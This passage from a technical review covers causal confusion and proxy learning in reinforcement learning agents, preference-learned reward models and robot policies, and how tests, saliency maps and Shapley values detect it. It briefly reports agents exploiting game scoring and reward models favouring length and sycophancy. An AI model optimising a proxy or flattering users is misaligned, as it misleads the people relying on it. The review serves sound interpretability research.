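Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information directly. Their agent, which uses a proprietary algorithm, explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no reward. The algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and proposed two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person then looked at a picture representing each and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. Without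 the person's choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two rewards collected 65.42%. Even with the person's choice, the agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the method needs access to the changed levels before the final test.

### Confusion in the reward itself

So far the reward has been correct. For many tasks nobody can write one down, and engineers learn it from people's preferences instead. A person sees two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that the person chooses B as

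P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards summed over each trajectory. If B's total is higher by 2, the formula gives 88%. Training adjusts a network r until it predicts the recorded choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise r. A proxy can get in at the first of these stages, before the agent has taken any action. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call this "reward confusion".

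In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion in simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert's behaviour, then used each task's true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them. They then hid the true reward, learned a new one from the labels, and compared policies trained on each.

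| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new trajectories almost perfectly but still produced poor policies. Each poor policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward it was trained on, so bad luck in reinforcement learning can't explain the result. In the feeding task, the poor policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

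In the feeding task, almost all the recorded trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from in front of the face. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in these data the signed difference in position predicts preferences about as well. The signed difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot kept moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. No trajectory in the data had shown that this was bad. In the reaching task, high reward was slightly correlated with fast joint movement in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

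These examples call for different remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is causally relevant to the task, but the learned reward used it in the wrong way. For itch scratching, Tien and colleagues supplied more data and larger networks, removed the irrelevant inputs and used error-free preferences, but the policy still failed. It improved sharply only when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

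Accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the problem either. When a simulated person made occasional errors, accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Training moves a policy towards the states that the learned reward scores most highly, and the recorded comparisons may not cover those states. When Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the recorded states, performance fell further. In one simpler task, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the learned reward roughly matched the true one once the dataset was large enough.

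The spinning robot's policy uses joint velocity because the learned reward model rewards it. The confusion is in the reward model, so diagnosing it requires examining that model.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of preference comparisons, each of which conveys at most one bit. If every recorded pair sets a large red box against a small blue one, no number of comparisons can reveal whether the person cares about size or colour. The method therefore also asks for a short reason, for example that the robot picked up the large box. A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that vector and a part at right angles to it. Training then makes the part along the vector account for the preference.

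The method was tested on robot tasks in which the larger cube always had the same colour in training, and the colours were swapped in the test. Across tests with changed conditions, it was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The simulated preferences came with correct reasons, but people do not always know or state why they prefer something.

### Reward models for language models

Developers train language models in much the same way. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The proxies here are features of style. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If people mostly chose responses that were both better and longer,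 a reward model can fit their choices by measuring length. Ye, Zheng and Zhang's method penalizes correlation between the reward and any feature on such a list, and they report better accuracy on preference data from other sources.

Writing the list is difficult because someone has to anticipate every proxy. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They divide the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and let only one of them determine the reward. A second predictor is trained to recover people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information there is useful to it. They report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But the division depends on the preference labels, and if length predicted those labels as well as quality did, then, as in the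 toy problem at q = 1, the labels would give no reason to discard length rather than quality.

A more direct test is to change the style of a response and leave its content alone. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the preferred response in each pair to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and tone. They measure how much the gap between the two responses' scores changes and whether the preference flips. They give less weight in training to pairs that are very sensitive to these changes. Because this test intervenes on the suspected proxy, it gives better evidence of reliance on that proxy than a correlation would, as long as the rewriting preserves the content. The researchers still have to judge for themselves that style should not matter.

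On the hard portion of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because the model had not yet learned the patterns that the measurement was meant to detect. Updating the measurements throughout training gave the best results.

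## Testing agents where the correlation is broken

We can find out which of two features an agent relies on by putting the agent in a situation where the features would lead to different actions and seeing which it follows, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. These tests are also the standard for judging explanation methods. If a method attributes an agent's braking to the brake light, changing the light should change the braking, and if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong. But many tests record only a lower score, which limits how well they can be used to judge an explanation.

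### What a drop in score proves

Getting from a lower score to causal confusion takes several steps:

1. In training, the proxy agreed with the task cause in almost every state.
2. The change breaks that agreement and leaves alone everything else that affects the agent's return.
3. An agent that relied on the task cause would therefore earn about as much as before.
4. This agent earns much less, so it relied on the proxy.

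A drop in return after the change does not by itself show that the agent relied on a proxy, because an agent that had never learned one could also lose return. The change can make the task harder or remove something that used to earn points. It can also make the images so unlike those in training that the network's output becomes erratic, whatever the network relied on before.

### Making the games easier

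Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out the first of these possibilities by making the task easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes Atari games as they run by overwriting their working memory, because the games' source code is proprietary. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains that in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Writing zeros to the colour cells turns every car black, and writing one number to all the movement cells makes the cars drive in line. Other edits stop the cars altogether, remove the enemies from Kangaroo, or make the opponent in Pong stand still after it returns the ball.

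The 2025 experiments tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, after training them for 200 million frames on the original games only. Six kinds of agent learned from pixels, including DQN (the first deep reinforcement learning method to master many Atari games), PPO (a common method that adjusts the policy directly) and IMPALA (built for training on many machines at once). Others received some description of the objects on the screen. Every kind of agent scored lower on the variations on average. IMPALA held up best among the pixel-based agents and still averaged above expert human level on the variations, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games used for the comparison with people.

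For that comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, then played a variation for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, but fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

| Game and change | PPO agent, original → changed | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 18 → 36 |
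| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
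| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores can mislead because a variation may simply give more or fewer points. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a randomly acting player in each version before calculating the change. In Freeway, that player scores 0 in the original game and 0.53 with the cars stopped. After this adjustment, PPO's score falls by 77% and people's scores rise by 99%.

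The human gains are probably somewhat inflated because everyone played the variation last, after more practice. Some games also had only about eight players, and in Frostbite the 95% confidence interval ran from 167 to 2,834 points before the change and from 1,369 to 15,306 after it. People also read a description of the game's aim beforehand, and the sample page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped. An agent learns the aim only from the points it earns. Still, practice is unlikely to explain why people scored five times as many points in Kangaroo while the agents scored none.

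### Which of these drops are shortcuts?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents show "consistent reliance on shortcuts". Their tests with human players are good evidence that most of the variations are no harder for someone who knows the aim of the game. But this addresses only one way the second step can fail, and the games differ a lot from one another.

Kangaroo is the clearest case of a score drop caused by something other than a learned proxy. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey, but she also scores by punching monkeys on the way. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys brought in 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the aim in the game's manual. With the monkeys gone, an agent that learned to punch them has no source of points. They also trained PPO agents from scratch on the version without dangers, and those agents scored 0 too,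 because they never reached the joey and so never learned that doing so was rewarded. These agents had no chance to pick up a proxy from the original game, so a score of 0 can't be evidence of one. Donkey Kong without its barrels gave the same result.

The Kangaroo agents do what the game's score rewards instead of what its designers intended, which is a fault in the reward, not causal confusion. In Seaquest and River Raid, agents earn most of their points by shooting, and the variations remove the targets or restrict the gun. People found other ways to score, but the agents had not learned any, so their failure is also due to something other than causal confusion, in this case a missing skill.

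Colour changes can give an agent unfamiliar input, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. The PPO agent sees Breakout in greyscale, so recolouring the paddle and ball changes their brightness. Its score fell from 391 to 4 after this change, but it scored 413 when all the bricks were turned red. The agent may have used brightness as a proxy for identifying the ball and been unable to find it once it was recoloured. The low score does not establish this, because a network that had broken down in any other way would also miss the ball and score about 4.

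A second version of Freeway also stops all the cars, apparently at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in that version, better than in the original game, but only 8 in the version in the table. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 in the table's version. So these agents didn't rely simply on the movement of the cars. An agent may wait for a nearby car to pass before it steps forward, in which case it would wait forever for a parked car. That rule uses the right feature, the car, but training never required it to handle a car that stays put.

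Ms. Pac-Man is closer to a case of shortcut learning. PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained directly on a different maze scored 2,228, almost as much as the 2,312 that other PPO agents scored on the original. Agents moved from the original maze to the new one scored 456. The new maze is therefore learnable, and the drop reflects what the agents learned in the old one, probably a remembered route. People tested in 2025 also did worse on a changed maze, losing about a third of their score, perhaps from fatigue or because they too had settled on a safe route.

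The best evidence comes from tests in Space Invaders that moved the shields by a few pixels. This hardly changes the picture or the game, and the points still come from the same targets. Yet DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved one pixel, and to 475 when they moved three. DQN must have relied on exact positions that a good player ignores. PPO lost far less, so the result applies to DQN and not to reinforcement learning in general.

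"Shortcuts" therefore describes only some of the drops. A useful control, from 2024, is to train the same algorithm on the variation and measure how much reward it gets there. If it does well, the algorithm can learn the variation, and the transferred agent's failure comes from its earlier training. If it also fails, the drop is weak evidence that the transferred agent relied on a proxy.

### Do agents that see objects do better?

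The scores of agents that receive objects instead of pixels fell less. SCoBots, which choose actions based on relations between objects, lost the least of any agent, about 20% of their normalised score overall. Their score fell by no more than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. In Breakout, an agent that saw only masks marking the objects' positions scored 259 before the recolouring and 256 after it.

Part of this difference arises because a list of positions and object types contains no colours, so a colour change barely tests an agent that reads one. The two agents that read such lists also had less to lose, since they scored 38 and 21 in the original Breakout, against 391 for the pixel-based PPO agent. When the rules of play changed, the object-based agents often failed too. In Kangaroo without dangers they all scored 0, as one would expect if the cause was the missing points rather than the form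 of their input.

### Crossing the instruction with the cue

A better test gives the agent two possible tasks and records which one it attempts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses this test on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In training, the instruction for task A always came with one visual cue and the instruction for task B with another. The test swapped the cues, so the robot received instruction A with B's cue or instruction B with A's.

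In one simulated test, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, using the arm on that side. The background was brown in every training example of the left-hand task and white in every example of the right-hand one. When the backgrounds are swapped, a policy that follows the instruction should still succeed, but one that relies on the background will competently put the cube on the wrong mat. Gerigk and colleagues counted successes and, separately, measured what they call the shortcut rate, the share of swapped-background episodes in which the robot attempted the task that had been paired with that background in training.

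| Test and policy | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and mats, π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Cube and mats, SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Bowls seen from two viewpoints, π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Bowls seen from two viewpoints, SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

π0 and SmolVLA had almost equally low success rates on the crossed pairs. π0 carried out the wrong task nearly every time, but SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, so it failed in some other way.

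The shortcut rate needs a baseline. A policy that picked one of the two tasks at random would attempt the cue's task in half the episodes, so a rate of 100% is strong evidence of following the cue, but 40% isn't. Gerigk and colleagues propose a training method that makes the task harder to infer from the images. In the bowl test, it reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success rate to 48%. In the cube test, a related model, π0.5, ended up with 39% success and a 39% shortcut rate, but a policy that chose tasks at random and sometimes failed would be expected to produce similar results.

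A physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right followed visual cues more often when the cues were stronger. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the task in training, a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5% of the crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with one of the tasks, the same variant followed the cues in every crossed trial. Each condition had 40 crossed trials and one trained policy, so the 17.5% figure is rough.

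All of these policies learned from demonstrations rather than reward, so the results are evidence about imitation learning. Gerigk and colleagues used 200 demonstrations of each task for the cube and 100 of each for the cup. Researchers could use the same design just as well on an agent trained by reward, provided the agent has learned two tasks.

The pairing of tasks with cues may look artificial, but large robot datasets contain it by accident. They combine collections from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and its own tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, whose viewpoint test Gerigk and colleagues adopted, work out how strong the resulting correlation is. For two equally large collections that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is

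4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each collection. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely, like S at q = 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint then still reveals which collection an example came from, but no longer which task.

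Xing and colleagues tested π0 on a real robot. Its tendency to do the task paired with the camera viewpoint in training scored 0.6, where lower is better, and its success rate was 0.2. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The tendency disappeared and the success rate rose to 0.75, even though the original two tasks still had one viewpoint each.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

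A looser version of the test keeps the scene and changes the robot's instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies new but feasible instructions in scenes familiar from training. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the one from training in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

The new tasks might also have been too hard for these policies. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from some of the scenes without changing the instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently been distracting the robots from tasks they could do. But they still failed 60% of the time without it, so the distraction explains only part of the failure.

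Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on a standard benchmark fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, because in most of the benchmark's scenes the picture alone shows which task is due. In the part of the benchmark where every task shares one scene, it fell to 10%. A policy can therefore score high on the benchmark while making little use of the instruction.

### The need for a suspect

Researchers must already suspect a cue to vary it independently of an instruction. Gerigk and colleagues knew that the background would matter because they had created the correlation themselves. Ten suspected features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations to test, and these leave out any feature that nobody thought of.

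An agent that passes one crossed test may still rely on proxies that the test didn't cover. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombines the colour of an object with its position and finds two faults. Some policies grasp the object in a familiar position whatever the instruction. Others respond to the word "red" with the downward movement that went with it in training, even when the red object is at the top. A test that changed only the background would miss the second fault, because the policy would still seem to follow the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines the same pattern, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement or location and the camera input only adjusts how the robot carries it out.

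Even a clear failure seldom shows which feature a policy relies on. Moving a camera changes the background, the lighting and the apparent position of every object at once, and a policy could be using any of them. Xing and colleagues describe three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from another part of the collection. The policies clearly weren't following the instruction, but Xing and colleagues could not say which features of the scene they were following, and call for interpretability methods that could identify them.

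## Saliency maps and feature attribution

Saliency maps and feature attributions score every part of the input, so in principle even a proxy that nobody suspected should get a high score. Each method computes its scores by changing the input in some way and measuring the response, so the meaning of a score depends on how the input was changed.

### Gradients, blurs and masks

The simplest map uses the gradient. If f(x) is one of the network's outputs, such as its score for braking, the saliency of pixel i is the size of

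∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The table of these derivatives for all outputs and pixels is called the Jacobian, so this is often called Jacobian saliency. It is quick to compute, but it describes only tiny changes. Suppose a network brakes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−20(L − 0.5))), where L is the brightness of the brake light from 0 to 1. With the light fully on, the probability is 0.99995 and its derivative is about 0.0009, so the light hardly registers. Yet switching the light off would cut the probability to 0.00005. The derivative of the expression 20(L − 0.5) is 20 everywhere, which is one reason to explain such raw scores, called logits, instead of probabilities.

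Moving an image along its gradient also tends to produce something that no longer looks like a real image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blur one small region at a time. For a frame I and a location (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location is

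S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²,

where π is the list of logits, one for each action. The calculation runs at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. A second map does the same for the critic's estimate of future reward. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new shape to the picture, as a grey square would. But the method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory, so low saliency on the ball can mean that the agent already knows where the ball is going.

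The formula also counts changes that don't affect behaviour. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so for an agent with six actions, a blur that raised every logit by 1 would score ½ × 6 = 3 but leave the policy unchanged. A later method, SARFA, corrects for this. As the survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, SARFA scores each feature on relevance and on specificity, which counts only effects on the action in question. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

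Object saliency measures how much a whole object affects the estimated return of an action. A program finds objects by matching templates, paints over one with the background colour, and records how much the estimate changes.

All three methods intervene on pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that a game renders each image from an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and paddle, and that no state would produce an image with one blurred patch. The network's response to such an image may therefore be a poor guide to how it would respond to a real change in the game.

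### Shapley values

When the state is a short list of quantities instead of an image, researchers often use Shapley values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has one alone. If the parties join a coalition in random order, each is equally likely to complete the majority, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

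For a policy, the features take the place of the parties, and v(T) is the probability of the chosen action when only the features in the set T are known. With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in T come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the actual probability of the action and its probability when no feature is known.

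The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from about a thousand for 10 features to about a billion for 30. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore estimates both v and the sum, for example by training a separate model to predict v.

Researchers must also choose which output to explain. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, Shapley values of an agent's value function explain neither its behaviour nor its performance. In the coin-game agent, for example, the actor and critic had learned different proxies, so an explanation of the critic's values can miss the proxy that the actor uses. Explaining the actual return can also give a misleading picture of behaviour. In a driving example from the 2025 paper, a road sign makes a car turn right at a junction. The sign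 gets credit when the turn is explained but not when the return is, because both roads lead to the destination by equally long routes.

### How to leave a feature out

A policy cannot run on half a state, so v(T) requires some rule for filling in the missing features. In the toy problem, this choice determines whether Shapley values can detect causal confusion at all. Take q = 1, so that C and S always agree in training, and take the policy that copies S. In the state C = S = 1 it chooses action 1. With only two features, the formula for S becomes

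φ_S = ½[v(S) − v(∅)] + ½[v(C, S) − v(C)],

and the formula for C is the same with the letters swapped. When nothing is known, the probability of action 1 is 0.5, and when S is known it is 1. The difficulty is v(C), because the policy needs S and we know only that C = 1. If we fill in S from its correlation with C, S must also be 1, so v(C) = 1. If we draw S independently of C, it is 1 half the time, so v(C) = 0.5.

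| Rule for filling in missing features | v(∅) | v(C) | v(S) | v(C, S) | Credit to C | Credit to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From their correlation with known features | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently of known features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correlation rule gives half the credit to a feature that the policy never uses. It would also give 0.25 to each feature for the policy that copies C, so its attributions cannot reveal the confusion. The independent rule gives that policy 0.5 for C and 0 for S, which distinguishes the two policies.

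The correlation rule does little better when q is slightly below 1. For the policy that copies S, in the same state, S receives 1 − q more credit than C (0.275 versus 0.225 at q = 0.95). Training reward favours the right policy by the same margin, so the rule separates S from C least in the tasks where an agent is most likely to learn the proxy.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same example, with a function that returns its first input while the second input always equals the first. They argue for the independent rule on causal grounds. Features may cause one another in the world, but the numbers entered into a program are causes of its output and nothing else. Entering a number by force is an intervention, which leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution:

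E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

Here Y is the program's output and X_rest is the set of inputs outside T. The SHAP software originally justified its Shapley values by the correlation rule but approximated them with the independent rule, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right quantity and object to later attempts to "improve" it.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the correlation rule for reinforcement learning. They prove that it approximates the original policy with the lowest average squared error possible from the known features alone. They object that the independent rule can create impossible states, where the policy's output is hard to interpret. They also see little value in the independent rule giving unused features exactly zero, since neural networks tend to use every input a little.

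In their own driving example, that choice gives credit to a feature the car doesn't use. The car meets two signs, one with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. It follows the arrows, and the paper states that it does not use the distances. The correlation rule still gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the turn, because either one is enough to identify the action. If we assume instead that the car guesses whenever it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0.

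The objection about impossible states is serious, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats it as a real drawback of the independent rule. The correlation rule has its own drawback, since it requires a model of how the features are related. In the toy problem, the independent rule runs the policy on C = 1 and S = 0, which never occurs in training. But this is the state we want to test when diagnosing causal confusion, because C and S call for different actions there. The objection is stronger for image-based agents, whose output on a strange image may be erratic.

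*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the independent rule for debugging and says every paper should state which rule it used. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third rule, which uses a causal model of the features themselves. If C causes S, forcing C to 1 also sets S to 1, and each feature again gets 0.25 for the policy that copies S. If a common cause sets both C and S, forcing C doesn't change S, so C gets 0 and S gets 0.5. This rule is useful for describing how events in the world lead to the action, but it can still hide that the policy reads only S.

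Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) still use the correlation rule in *ReShap*. They compress Atari frames into 16 numbers, compute Shapley values for them by that rule, and then train a decision tree or a linear model to imitate the agent on the states the agent visits. They judge these simpler models by their return and by how well they match the agent's actions. At q = 1, neither measure could distinguish a tree that splits on C from one that splits on S.

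### A leaked answer at the top of the screen

The most favourable evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added the proxy themselves. They trained agents to predict an expert's actions in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that showed the expert's most likely action. They trained control agents the same way but gave their hint pixels random values. After 3 million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games, and they marked the hint pixels for the agents given real hints.

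The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched a hint-trained agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and answered questions each time.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

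The number of participants who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. After watching the plain video, 67.7% said the hint-trained agent mainly looked at the ball, and after seeing the saliency maps, the same share said it mainly looked at the hint pixels.

Every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. But students who changed their answers generally wrote that the first agent had been attending to "the green dots", which suggests that the maps were responsible. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent. The conditions were also unusually easy, because the proxy was a small patch separate from the game, the students had a sound agent for comparison, and the coloured dots along the top were obviously not part of Breakout. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues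 verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves.

The maps also suggested, but did not prove, that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were tracking the corridors they had cleared and ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### What happens when researchers test the readings

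Such checks were rare. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated salient areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three had any further experimental support. For one, this was just more saliency maps from further runs of the game, and for the other two it involved changing the input. Some claims could not be tested. One said that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to refute with any observation.

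They propose stating every such claim in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For the confused car, X would be the brake light, R would be a link between the lit light and braking, and B would be braking only when the light is on. One could test this claim by keeping the light on while the road is clear.

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games whose state they could edit, so the game itself drew every altered frame. They looked for changes that preserve the concept in question, such as moving all the bricks sideways while keeping the gap between them intact. The risk is a "fat-hand" intervention, which accidentally changes something else that matters.

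#### The tunnel in Breakout

Good Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it to bounce along the top. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but shifting the bricks to the left weakened its saliency and shifting them to the right strengthened it. This counts against the popular reading that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because a tunnel should then be about as salient anywhere in the wall. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original pattern.

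The saliency therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, and the map does not support the general claim about tunnels. However, the test compared maps and did not record where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the usual place.

#### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent might be using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic. They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

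All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers lowered it most. But in every version, the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern over time as it originally had. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant, so viewers could not have predicted from the maps which runs would go badly.

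The saliency maps highlighted the score, and the intervention showed that the score did affect the agent's play. The score doesn't determine the correct move, so this agent was probably causally confused. The maps alone could identify the score only as a possible influence, and their brightness didn't indicate how much the agent relied on it.

#### The distance of enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. The researchers measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. The correlations ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, where a negative value means that closer enemies were more salient. One enemy's correlation was −0.275 and highly significant. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on its saliency. The correlation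 of −0.275 shrank to −0.028, and none of the five exceeded 0.063 in absolute value.

The agents all shared one design, chosen arbitrarily, and the researchers picked claims that were popular or striking. The tests therefore show that plausible readings of saliency maps can be wrong, but not how often. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it.

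### Proxies that nobody suspects

Methods that score the whole input should be able to reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the added signal, they inserted it into images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of its predictions switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

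They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which scores above 0.75 count as high and random images score close to zero. The results below are for estimating bone age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the signal.

| Comparison | Similarity across four gradient-based methods |
|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
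| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 |

When a user knew about the tag and looked at a tagged image, the maps marked the tag. But they also partly marked it for normal models, so a user could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. On untagged images, the spurious model's maps were only weakly similar to a normal model's for three of the four methods (scores of 0.35 to 0.39), but a user with just one model can't make that comparison. The methods did poorly on the blur even when the user knew to look for it.

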